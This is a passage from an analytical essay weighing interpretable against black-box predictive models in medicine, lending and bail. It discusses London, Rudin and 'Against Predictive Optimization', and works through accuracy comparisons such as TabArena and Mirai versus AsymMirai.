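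Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggest a way to extend reliabilism to this problem. They treat the person and the model together as one process and ask whether that process is reliable. Part of the evidence is complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases when:

error of the team < the smaller of (error of the person alone, error of the model alone)

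A doctor and a model achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. If the doctor is wrong in 20% of cases and the model in 15%, the two together must be wrong in fewer than 15%. A team that is wrong in 17% does better than the doctor but worse than the model. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that research teams still struggle to achieve complementarity. It is also a relative measure, so a poor doctor and a poor model can achieve it, and nobody can calculate it until the true outcomes are known. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat a record of complementarity as one sign of reliability among several, along with evidence that performance stays stable when developers update the model.

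### Unusual patients and hidden value choices

A model that is right about 90% of the patients in its tests may be wrong about most patients of some rare kind, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which kind. A doctor using a points score can sometimes see the problem. For example, she can check that NEWS2 leaves out frailty and worry more about a frail patient than the total suggests. With a black box, she may not know whether the model already accounts for frailty, or whether the tests included anyone like this patient.

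Doctors face a similar difficulty with drugs, because their patients often differ from the people in trials. London proposes that developers find the limits of a model's accuracy and that regulators restrict its use accordingly. This works for factors that somebody thought to test, such as age or type of scanner.

Another remedy is a model that reports its uncertainty. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that collaboration between people and AI requires epistemic humility, a willingness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a framework from MIT researchers that adds a module to existing clinical models. The module flags predictions that are more confident than the evidence warrants and suggests a further test or a specialist's opinion. Such warnings also need validation, since a module could easily miss a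 kind of patient its developers never considered.

Even an accurate prediction does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief in the prediction is not enough to justify either choice.

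A model that recommends treatments can conceal a choice about which outcomes matter most. If it ranks them by expected survival, it may put the wrong one first for a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma blame this on the lack of options, not the opacity, and want systems to list several suitable treatments with their risks. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) allows that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but thinks more is needed for decisions like this one, which doctor and patient are supposed to make together. In his example, a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects, but her doctor cannot tell her why this is likely to work better than the alternatives.

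A defender of London could answer that the woman mainly needs to know how patients like her have fared after each treatment. Doctors can tell her this about a drug even when nobody understands how it works. A ranking of treatments does not give her this information, and it mixes a prediction with a judgement about what matters. The hospital could require separate predictions of survival and side effects for each treatment, backed by trials, and let the patient and her doctor weigh them. This would remove most of the hidden value choice, even if the model remained a black box.

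A more accurate prognosis would not settle disputes that arise because nobody has made clear whether a treatment cannot work or the hospital is rationing it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that this is often why families and doctors clash over ending treatment.

### Credit and bail

London's first premise applies equally well outside medicine. Nobody has a complete causal theory of why people default on loans or commit crimes, so it would be odd to require one from a model. But the comparison with medicine fails when it comes to testing.

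A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is cancerous, whatever a model predicted, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. Its default rate is 5%, but its records would be the same whether all 300 refusals were correct or all were mistakes. Courts have the same problem with defendants they detain. The decision can also change the outcome, as intensive care did for the asthma patients. A high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, and a defendant who loses a job while in jail may become more likely to offend later.

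Trials could overcome part of this difficulty, but they are rare in both fields. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, at a cost it can limit in advance. A credit model that passed such a test and regular audits would come fairly close to London's conditions, if the lender measured harm to borrowers as well as its own losses. A court cannot release people it considers dangerous just to test a score, so it could at most randomize which judges see the score.

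A patient usually wants what her doctor wants, so a more accurate model serves her, whereas a defendant may spend weeks in jail to protect other people. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability even in medicine when hospitals allocate scarce resources. If that is right, London's argument is weaker for allocating intensive care beds and donated kidneys, where one patient's gain is another's loss, than for reading a scan. One reply, collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, is that justice requires good reasons for a decision and a chance to challenge it, which institutions can often provide without explaining how a tool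 works.

London's case for tolerating opacity is hard to apply to bail because it depends on the black box being more accurate than the alternatives. The record of COMPAS in Broward County does not support Durán and Jongsma's description of it, in a footnote, as "highly accurate." The three-rule list from CORELS is about as accurate, so a court that put accuracy first would still have no reason to choose COMPAS.

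## The case against automating the decision

Rudin and London disagree mainly about which kind of model an institution should use. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) question whether an institution should base the decision on a prediction at all. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction.

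College admissions illustrate the three criteria. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet them all, because people wrote the rule without machine learning. A model trained to copy admissions officers' past decisions doesn't predict a future event, and a model that ranks high schools doesn't make predictions about individual applicants. But a college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions meets all three criteria. A court that released people according to Rudin's three-rule list would also meet them, because an algorithm learned those rules from arrest data.

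Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible applications. They chose eight to examine closely, all of them consequential, still in use and reasonably well documented:

| Tool | Decision | Construct | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Release before trial, or bail amount | Pretrial risk | New arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years |
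| HireVue | Whom to interview or hire | Job performance | A measure such as sales or client ratings |
| EAB Navigate | Which students to help | Dropping out | Varies, such as enrolment until next autumn |
| Upstart | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide model | Whether to request a welfare check | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk |
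| Optum ImpactPro | Who gets extra medical care | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Velogica | Whether to insure a life, and at what rate | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

Two of the eight examples fit the definition only loosely. COMPAS did not come from a learning algorithm, and Facebook's model seems to copy a human assessment instead of predicting an event. The loose fit matters less because most of the objections concern prediction and would apply even to a formula that experts wrote by hand.

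### Seven flaws

Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws that undermine vendors' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They trace each flaw to an ordinary step in building or using a predictive model, and argue that better engineering can't easily remove it.

A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing her courses and the other because he is moving to another city. Both get the same score, but tutoring could help only the first student stay enrolled.

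A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Health systems use ImpactPro to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but no database records need directly, so the model predicts costs instead. Wang and colleagues report that Obermeyer and colleagues showed the problem with this in 2019: people have unequal access to care, so their costs are often a poor guide to their needs. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $4,000. A perfect model of costs would rank the first patient far above the second, even though the second needs the extra care at least as much.

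External validation would not expose this mistake, because the model might also predict costs very well at another hospital. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add that developers who predict costs are not simply naive, since hospitals collect much of their data for billing. The problem is also common outside medicine. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) gives the example of data scientists who care about the "authenticity" of student writing and have to construct a proxy for it from whatever outcomes they have.

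Distribution shift affects even models built on large datasets. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Yet in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the original cases. The score's thresholds therefore overstate the danger there, and courts detain too many people.

Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used thousands of facts about each child from a long-running study to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. Machine learning did about as well as simple models with a few variables, and neither was accurate. Wang and colleagues also cite Epic's sepsis model, which performed much worse in an outside test than the company had claimed.

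Unequal performance between groups follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose a model flags 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of its flags are correct in each. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 500 reoffend, it correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of those who don't reoffend. In a group of 1,000 of whom 200 reoffend, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 80, which is 10% of those who don't reoffend. A developer could equalize these two error rates only by making one of the other two measures unequal. Which measures to equalize is a political question, and Wang and colleagues complain that developers rarely justify their choice or consult the people affected.

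People also need a way to contest a decision. A glitch in the Allegheny tool gave some families wrong scores, but they didn't know about the errors and had no chance to correct them. Proper appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight applications seemed to offer an adequate way to contest a decision, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how much harm the lack of one can do.

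Finally, people change their behaviour to get a better score. For example, COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal," and they can easily guess that it is safer to disagree.

Wang and colleagues checked all 56 combinations of seven flaws and eight applications. Their table lists concrete evidence for 22 and partial or circumstantial evidence, such as findings about similar tools or their own analysis, for the other 34. They blame much of the lack of concrete evidence on secretive vendors and too little research. That is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't establish how serious a flaw is in a particular product. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool each have concrete evidence for six of the seven flaws, while Velogica has none for any. The eight applications are also not a random sample of the 47. In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies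 keep trying (and failing)*, a summary for general readers, the researchers claim only that their analysis "hints" at the same flaws in other applications.

### What an interpretable model would fix

An interpretable model would help most with contestability. If the model consists of three rules, a defendant can read them and check whether the court counted her prior offences correctly, though she still needs someone with the authority to fix a mistake. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest replacing complex models with simple ones for this reason.

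Reading a model can also help people notice other flaws, as it did when researchers found the asthma rule, but it doesn't remove them. A short formula that predicts costs still doesn't measure need. The arithmetic of unequal errors applies to any imperfect model, and a points score can't distinguish a student who is failing from one who is moving unless someone records the difference. People may also find a model easier to game when they can see its inputs, unless, as Rudin hopes, they can improve their scores only by becoming more creditworthy.

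The limits to prediction strengthen Rudin's argument against London's, but not against that of Wang and colleagues. If nothing predicts an outcome well, a court loses little accuracy by choosing a readable model, but its predictions are still poor. FICO chose simpler regression models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better. Wang and colleagues point out that traditional credit scores still have many problems, and conclude that interpretability "on its own is not a panacea."

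### The burden of proof

Until now, critics have had to show that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues want developers and the institutions that deploy their tools to show beforehand how they deal with each flaw. Their rubric has 27 questions, two to five for each flaw. Advocates and journalists can put them to a developer, and developers can use them to find problems before release. A developer without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to proceed. For example, a county that wanted to screen families would have to explain how well foster placement measures maltreatment and what a family could do about a wrong score.

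London also expects developers to produce evidence before anyone relies on a model. If a tool had passed his prospective trials, the objection that good predictions may not improve decisions would no longer apply to it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) proposes a similar minimum test of validity, value-alignment and reliability, starting with whether the decision can be turned into a prediction problem at all. Wang and colleagues don't say who would judge a developer's answers, and without a body to do so, enforcing the burden of proof would depend on public pressure.

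Wang and colleagues have changed the wording of their conclusion. In a 2022 abstract, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", a phrase they kept in the February 2023 draft. They reasoned that the public had accepted these systems because of the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so an institution that broke those promises was exceeding the power entrusted to it. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". They kept "legitimacy" in the title and still placed the burden of proof on developers.

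The newer wording is easier to defend because it needs no theory of political authority, but a vendor can more easily avoid the objection by promising less. The developers of the Allegheny tool compared its accuracy to a mammogram's, and later found that their original estimates had been too optimistic. If they had promised only to do slightly better than the county's existing staff, critics would have needed to compare the tool with the staff.

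### Why the argument is strongest for bail and child welfare

The argument is about forecasts of people's futures. Detecting a tumour in a scan means estimating something already true, so it doesn't fit the definition. London's best examples are of this kind, and he and Wang could both be right about them.

Hospital warning scores are harder to classify. eCART meets all three criteria, because it uses machine learning to predict whether a patient will deteriorate and nurses act on its alerts. But Wang and colleagues think prediction is most limited for social outcomes, which depend on more than relatively regular physical or biological processes. eCART's AUC is much higher than COMPAS's, which fits this view. The hospital also finds out within a day whether the patient got worse.

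Wang and colleagues demand more justification for automating a decision when a government makes it, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions, and so does an investigation that could end with the removal of a child. The case against automation is weaker for credit, because a loan refusal may meet only one condition if other lenders use different criteria.

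### What could take the model's place

A court that stops using a risk score still has to decide whom to release, and one option is to leave this to the judge. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that officials need discretion because no policy anticipates every case. Judges who override risk scores often have moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Rudin's rule list flags men aged 18 to 20 because youth predicts rearrest, so using age may make the prediction more accurate and the decision less fair. But Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, thinks that for now predictive tools should support human decision-makers rather than replace them.

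Another option is a rule that people agree on after deliberation. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups such as healthcare workers, older people and those with weak immune systems. Age served partly as a rough predictor of who would die, but healthcare workers were also given priority partly because they had put themselves in danger for others. Ranking everyone by risk of death would have excluded that second reason. People could understand the categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come.

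Narayanan takes another argument for such rules from a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom. Officials usually can't say in advance how much safety they would give up for how much freedom. They find out what they value by comparing actual policies. But predictive optimization requires someone to choose the goal first, and that person may be a programmer who picks whatever is easiest to predict.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang point out that rules are often crude, that governments rarely test whether they work, and that well-organized groups can get themselves added to the list. Wang and colleagues accept these criticisms in part, but reply that governments could test their rules and that simple numerical formulas can be nearly as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest using predictions to help define the categories, which is a sensible compromise but again requires choosing what to predict.

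A partial lottery selects at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. It suits college places or research grants, where nobody can reliably tell which of many good candidates will do best. A lottery makes this uncertainty clear, whereas small differences in scores can obscure it. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail decisions, where equal treatment matters more.

Institutions can also reduce the need to rank people. Suppose a job-training programme has 100 places, and 40% of the people a model selects benefit. Improving the model so that 45% benefit would help five more people. Adding 20 places would help about eight more, if the extra participants were as likely to benefit as the first 100. The better option depends on what each costs. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work and a study of unemployment in Germany which found that when places are very scarce, adding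 more usually does more good than improving the predictions. Sometimes institutions can offer everyone a cheaper form of help. Reminders, for instance, reduce the number of defendants who miss court dates.

### The reply that people predict too

The main reply to Wang is that someone still has to make a prediction when the model is removed. A judge who detains someone as dangerous is also forecasting that person's behaviour, and two judges may make different forecasts from the same file. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Liu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, report that people on average predict less well than statistical models when both have the same information.

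Wang and colleagues argue that predictive models are less accurate than vendors claim, citing evidence that people with little knowledge of criminal justice predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. They add that human decisions, though messy, leave room for continuing debate about bias and values, while an algorithm applies one definition of fairness to everyone as if that debate were settled.

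This second answer works better for a legislature than for a bail judge. According to Liu and colleagues, judges often have to decide quickly and with little information, so they have little time to deliberate about values. Most of the seven flaws also apply to judges, who learn no more than a model's developers do about what detained people would have done if released. A defendant can at least ask a judge for reasons and appeal, but that advantage depends on the reasons being genuine.

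The reply is therefore a good argument against replacing a score with unguided judgement. It is a much weaker argument against lotteries, extra capacity or reminders, which don't require forecasting what a particular person will do. Wang and colleagues accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every available alternative would cause other serious harms. So anyone who wants to remove a model shares the burden of proof and has to say what would replace it.

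### Predicting what the decision will change

Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by comparing some policy decisions to taking an umbrella. You only need to know whether it will rain, since you already know what an umbrella does and carrying one won't affect the weather. Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans, in which a model would identify patients likely to die too soon to benefit. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Wang and colleagues object that the plan assumes everyone with the same risk of death would benefit equally from surgery. They would object less to a plan that affected only the riskiest 1%.

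Liu and colleagues think most such decisions resemble prescribing a drug, where the doctor needs to know how much the drug will help this patient. They want institutions to design the prediction together with the intervention. Take supervised release, in which a defendant goes home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Let Y(0) be 1 if the defendant would miss a court date without supervision and 0 otherwise, let Y(1) be the same for release with supervision, and let X be the recorded facts about the defendant. A court could choose whom to supervise in two ways:

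by risk: supervise if E[Y(0) | X] > t

by effect: supervise if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Suppose a court can supervise only one of two defendants. The first has a 60% chance of missing court without supervision and a 58% chance with it. The second has a 30% chance without it and a 15% chance with it. If the court chose by risk, it would supervise the first defendant and reduce the chance of a missed date by two percentage points. If it chose by how much supervision would help, it would supervise the second and reduce the chance by 15 points.

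How often the two methods give different results has to be measured. One American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with the highest scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 evaluation which found that the services helped people with moderate scores the most. Their own estimates for Cook County, Illinois, suggest that supervision prevented somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that its effect also differed by race. They don't consider these estimates strong enough to support a policy. Officials who believe that riskier people deserve closer supervision should defend this as a moral view, not as a matter of efficiency.

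Estimating effects is harder than estimating risk, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without supervision. Researchers must either run a randomized trial or assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's past decisions and the outcome. That assumption fails if judges responded to a defendant's manner in court and his manner also predicts whether he will return. Choosing by risk can also be the right policy when an institution wants to help the worst-off first, even if others would benefit more. Better estimates may change little in practice. In one large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended job programmes by their estimated effect on each client, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

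## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

An institution that decides to use predictions despite the objections of Wang and colleagues still has to choose between a readable model and a black box. The choice depends partly on how much accuracy the readable model would give up. Rudin expects almost no loss on tables of meaningful features, while London's argument is strongest where the loss is large. Only measurement can settle which of them is right about a given decision. The answer differs between a table of loan applications and a mammogram, and it also depends on who built each model and how hard they tried.

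### Courts and lenders

Rudin reports that the three-rule CORELS list has similar error rates to COMPAS in Broward County, but she gives no figures or intervals, so it is unclear how much the rates differ. She also helped develop CORELS. CORELS had an advantage in this comparison because it learned its rules from Broward County records, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places.

COMPAS is also a weak benchmark. Matching it shows that a court gains little from asking more than 130 questions, but not that three rules can match the best available black box. For that claim, Rudin relies on two other studies of reoffending, one of them her own. In both, standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

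She also says, again without giving figures, that readable models and black boxes performed equally well in the 2018 FICO contest on credit default. Her own team entered a readable model, but entrants were instructed to build a black box, so more effort probably went into black boxes than into readable models.

### Additive models against boosted trees

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison and includes measures of uncertainty. Its 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 used in earlier research, represent real prediction tasks and have between 500 and 250,000 training cases each. The study compared an additive model, the explainable boosting machine, with several black boxes, including three versions of gradient-boosted trees, the family to which eCART belongs. It ran each of these methods with its default settings and 200 randomly chosen alternatives,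 with a limit of one hour per setting on each split of the data.

The table gives AUCs after tuning for five of the datasets. TabPFNv2, in the last column, is a newer kind of black box.

| Outcome | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best boosted trees | TabPFNv2 | Reported ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant's credit risk | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.773 | 0.020–0.025 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | not run | 0.004 |
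| Customer leaves | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.008–0.013 |
| Insurance purchase | 0.735 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.011–0.015 |
| Airline passenger satisfied | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | not run | up to 0.001 |

On the two credit datasets, the additive model trails the best boosted trees by 0.013 and 0.002. The first gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty. On that dataset, the additive model scored higher with its default settings (0.790) than after tuning, which also suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Picking the best of three tree methods also slightly favors the trees. On a diabetes dataset, the additive model scored 0.839 and the best trees 0.838.

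Which interpretable model is chosen affects accuracy more than the choice between an additive model and a black box. For a card issuer, an additive model closes almost all of the 0.040 gap between logistic regression and boosted trees. An issuer that left the additive model out of its comparison might wrongly conclude that accuracy requires a black box.

Several members of the *TabArena* team develop competing black boxes, and none declares a stake in the additive model. The additive model's developers supplied the range of settings for tuning it. The close results on credit are therefore hard to attribute to favouritism towards readable models. However, the benchmark averages eight copies of most models, including the additive one, and a lender would find a single set of curves easier to read.

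The additive model is much less accurate on some datasets. When Erickson and colleagues predicted the noise made by an airfoil, the model's typical error was 47% larger than that of the best boosted trees. On a dataset of chemical activity, it was 13% larger. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models perform worse when many inputs act together. A pair term can show how speed and angle combine, but not how their joint effect changes with a third input.

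These results fit Semenova and colleagues' argument about noise, since physical measurements are fairly precise, while loan repayment depends on many events that nobody recorded. Bail and credit decisions probably resemble the card data more than the airfoil data.

Smaller comparisons need more caution. In the benchmark from the additive model's own documentation, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, the model scored an AUC of 0.898 on a heart-disease dataset, against 0.851 for boosted trees. Plain logistic regression scored 0.895 on the same data, so the additive model's large lead over the trees is more likely due to the trees fitting this dataset poorly than to any benefit of readability.

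Rudin has warned that tuning one method can change its accuracy more than switching to another. The *TabArena* results on credit card default support this. Tuning a random forest, another black box made of trees, raised its AUC from 0.765 to 0.780, a gain several times as large as the gap between the additive model and the boosted trees.

An institution also can't tell in advance which readable method will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Additive models and automatically discovered formulas did best when the task was to predict a quantity. On the 79 datasets where the task was to predict a category, such as default or no default, no method was consistently best, and measured properties of the data did not help predict which would be. A bank that tries only one readable method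 may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it has to give up for a readable model. Trying several takes computing time, and the methods that search for very short models are among the slowest.

### Models trained in advance on other tables

Boosted trees learn each new table from scratch, whereas TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, is a neural network already trained on a broad collection of other tables. The user gives it labelled cases and unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass. Erickson and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 beat the other methods by a large margin overall on the 33 datasets small enough for it (at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features).

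TabPFNv2's advantage over the additive model varies widely between datasets. It cut the typical error by more than 40% on airfoil noise, raised AUC by 0.016 on insurance purchases, and gained almost nothing on departing customers. On loan applicants it was slightly worse than the additive model, though combining several versions of TabPFNv2 raised its AUC to 0.792.

A later version handles larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that this version outperformed tuned boosted trees on datasets with up to 50,000 cases. The developers' internal benchmark covers more than 100 uses in fields including healthcare and finance, but the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The comparison is also with boosted trees, not additive models.

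These networks have probably widened the accuracy gap on small tables where complicated patterns matter. The published credit results don't show the same for lending, and the later version's lead over trees doesn't establish a lead over an additive model. These networks are also harder to examine. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some recognizable structure inside TabPFN, but says researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

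### Mammograms

Rudin reports that the image networks she favours, which compare parts of pictures, are about as accurate as the black boxes researchers built them from. Researchers have published accuracy figures for a pair of models in breast-cancer screening.

Mirai is a deep network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on screening mammograms from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. One network extracts features from each of four images, two of each breast, and a second network combines the features into a prediction.

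Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, used altered images to work out part of how Mirai predicts risk. When they replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the image contained a visible lesion. Mirai evidently relied on differences between the two breasts.

They then built AsymMirai, a simpler model based on that idea. It keeps the design of the first network but replaces the second with a short calculation. It compares matching places in the left and right breasts, takes the largest difference from each of the two views and averages them. A radiologist can see where those differences are but not exactly what the first network measured there, so AsymMirai is much less readable than a points score.

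Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on patients in a mammography collection from Emory University. The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Prediction period | Patients | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |

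Mirai performed slightly better, though Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar. The intervals overlap, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Both models scored the same patients, and a test that takes this into account gives P values of 0.002 for one year and below 0.001 for three and five years.

Rudin is a senior member of the AsymMirai team, which had a strong incentive to make the interpretable model succeed. AsymMirai was also trained on other patients in the Emory collection, while Mirai was trained on patients from a different hospital, so a test on data from neither source might show a larger gap. However, AsymMirai may have been at a disadvantage because it produces one score for all five periods, while Mirai produces a separate prediction for each.

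AsymMirai's readability helped the researchers find particular mistakes. In some false alarms, the highlighted difference came from a badly positioned breast or an implant that appeared in only one of the images. AsymMirai was also much more accurate for women in whom it highlighted nearly the same place at successive screenings, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. But that group had only 183 patients, and the result needs repeating elsewhere before a hospital relies on it.

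An interpretable model that doesn't use the images can also be nearly as accurate as one that does. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes a study by the group that later developed Mirai, with 3,978 patients in the test set. An image network reached an AUC of 0.68, and logistic regression on ordinary clinical risk factors reached 0.67. Combining the images and risk factors gave 0.70, while Tyrer-Cuzick, an established clinical formula, reached 0.62.

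Mirai is a stronger network than that one. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that it beat Tyrer-Cuzick by 0.67 to 0.61 in a later comparison. Some of that gap may be due to Tyrer-Cuzick being a weak interpretable model, just as some of the gap on credit card default was due to the weakness of logistic regression.

The gap between Mirai and AsymMirai is also not fixed. *Mammo-FM* (2025) notes that both use the same rather limited first network, and describes versions of each with a stronger one. Better methods for extracting features from images can therefore improve the interpretable model too.

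### From an AUC gap to wrong decisions

AUC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds, but a hospital normally uses only one or two. The number and kind of extra mistakes depend on where the hospital sets those thresholds and on how common the outcome is, so a gap of 0.05 in AUC does not mean that one model makes five more mistakes per hundred patients.

Nurses at Johns Hopkins assess hospital patients' risk of falling with a checklist that adds up points for age, medication, mobility and other risk factors. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) recalculated the points from data and added some information from hospital records. They analysed 34,210 hospital stays, about 41% of which they had labelled high-risk. The old score had an AUC of 0.86, the new one 0.91 and a black-box model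 built from boosted trees 0.94.

Both checklists are readable, but the arithmetic for the 0.05 between them is the same as for any pair of models. At the threshold of 6 points, both scores catch 95% of high-risk patients. The old one wrongly flags 46% of low-risk patients and the new one 33%. At 13 points, the old score catches 29% and wrongly flags 4%, while the new one catches 34% and wrongly flags 2%. In 10,000 stays with the same mix of patients, 4,076 would be high-risk and 5,924 low-risk:

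| Per 10,000 stays | Old score, 6 points | New score, 6 points | Old score, 13 points | New score, 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients missed | 204 | 204 | 2,894 | 2,690 |
| Low-risk patients flagged | 2,725 | 1,955 | 237 | 118 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,929 | 2,159 | 3,131 | 2,808 |

At a threshold of 6 points, the gap in AUC means 770 fewer wrong decisions, all of them unnecessary precautions avoided. At 13 points, the same gap means only about 320 fewer, but most of that improvement comes from finding more high-risk patients, which may be worth more.

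For Mirai and AsymMirai, a rough conversion from the AUCs alone needs an assumption. Suppose that the scores of women who develop cancer and of those who don't form two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d widths (standard deviations) apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

sensitivity at 90% specificity = Φ(d − 1.28)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Mirai's five-year AUC of 0.71 gives d = 0.78 and a sensitivity of about 31%. AsymMirai's 0.66 gives d = 0.58 and about 24%.

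In a group of 10,000 women with the same proportion of cancer diagnoses as the Emory validation group, 290 would develop cancer. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the women who stay healthy, each model would raise 971 false alarms, but Mirai would flag about 90 of the women who develop cancer and AsymMirai about 70. If flagged women received an extra scan that caught cancers earlier, missing 20 more women would be a serious harm to accept for readability, and London's argument would fully apply. The gap would have no practical effect if the flag didn't change the women's care.

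Even a small gap can matter when both models are very accurate. On airline satisfaction, the additive model has an AUC of 0.986, so it misranks about 1.4% of pairs of satisfied and dissatisfied passengers. The boosted trees, at 0.995, misrank 0.5%. The gap is only 0.009, but the additive model makes nearly three times as many ranking errors. The gap of 0.002 on card default is negligible.

### Why a measured gap can shrink, grow or reverse

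All these comparisons hold the data fixed, but data often contain faults. An earlier test of Mirai on the Emory collection included diagnostic mammograms, although Mirai is meant for routine screening. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Replacing Mirai with AsymMirai changed the score by the same amount.

Comparing the old 0.76 with AsymMirai's 0.66 would have doubled the apparent gap. *A new Time-decay Radiomics Integrated Network (TRINet)* (2024) warns against comparing AUCs across different test sets, and its own results illustrate the problem, with a reimplemented Mirai reaching a five-year AUC of 0.787 on its data.

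Labels can also be flawed. Falls are rare in hospital, and precautions prevent some of them, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled patients by the care they had received. A patient counted as high-risk if staff had used at least six resource-intensive precautions in each three-day window for at least half of the stay. A model that predicts this label well is partly predicting what nurses do. Patients fell in 108 of the stays labelled low-risk. The researchers also excluded most of the stays between the two extremes, which makes ranking patients by risk easier than it would be on a real ward.

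The boosted trees' published lead of 0.03 over the new checklist could therefore be too large, because it may partly reflect how well the trees reproduce the labelling rule. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues report that the checklist was more robust than the trees when they changed the number of precautions in the definition. But they had designed the checklist's method for this task and tuned the trees only lightly, so a better black box might have led by more.

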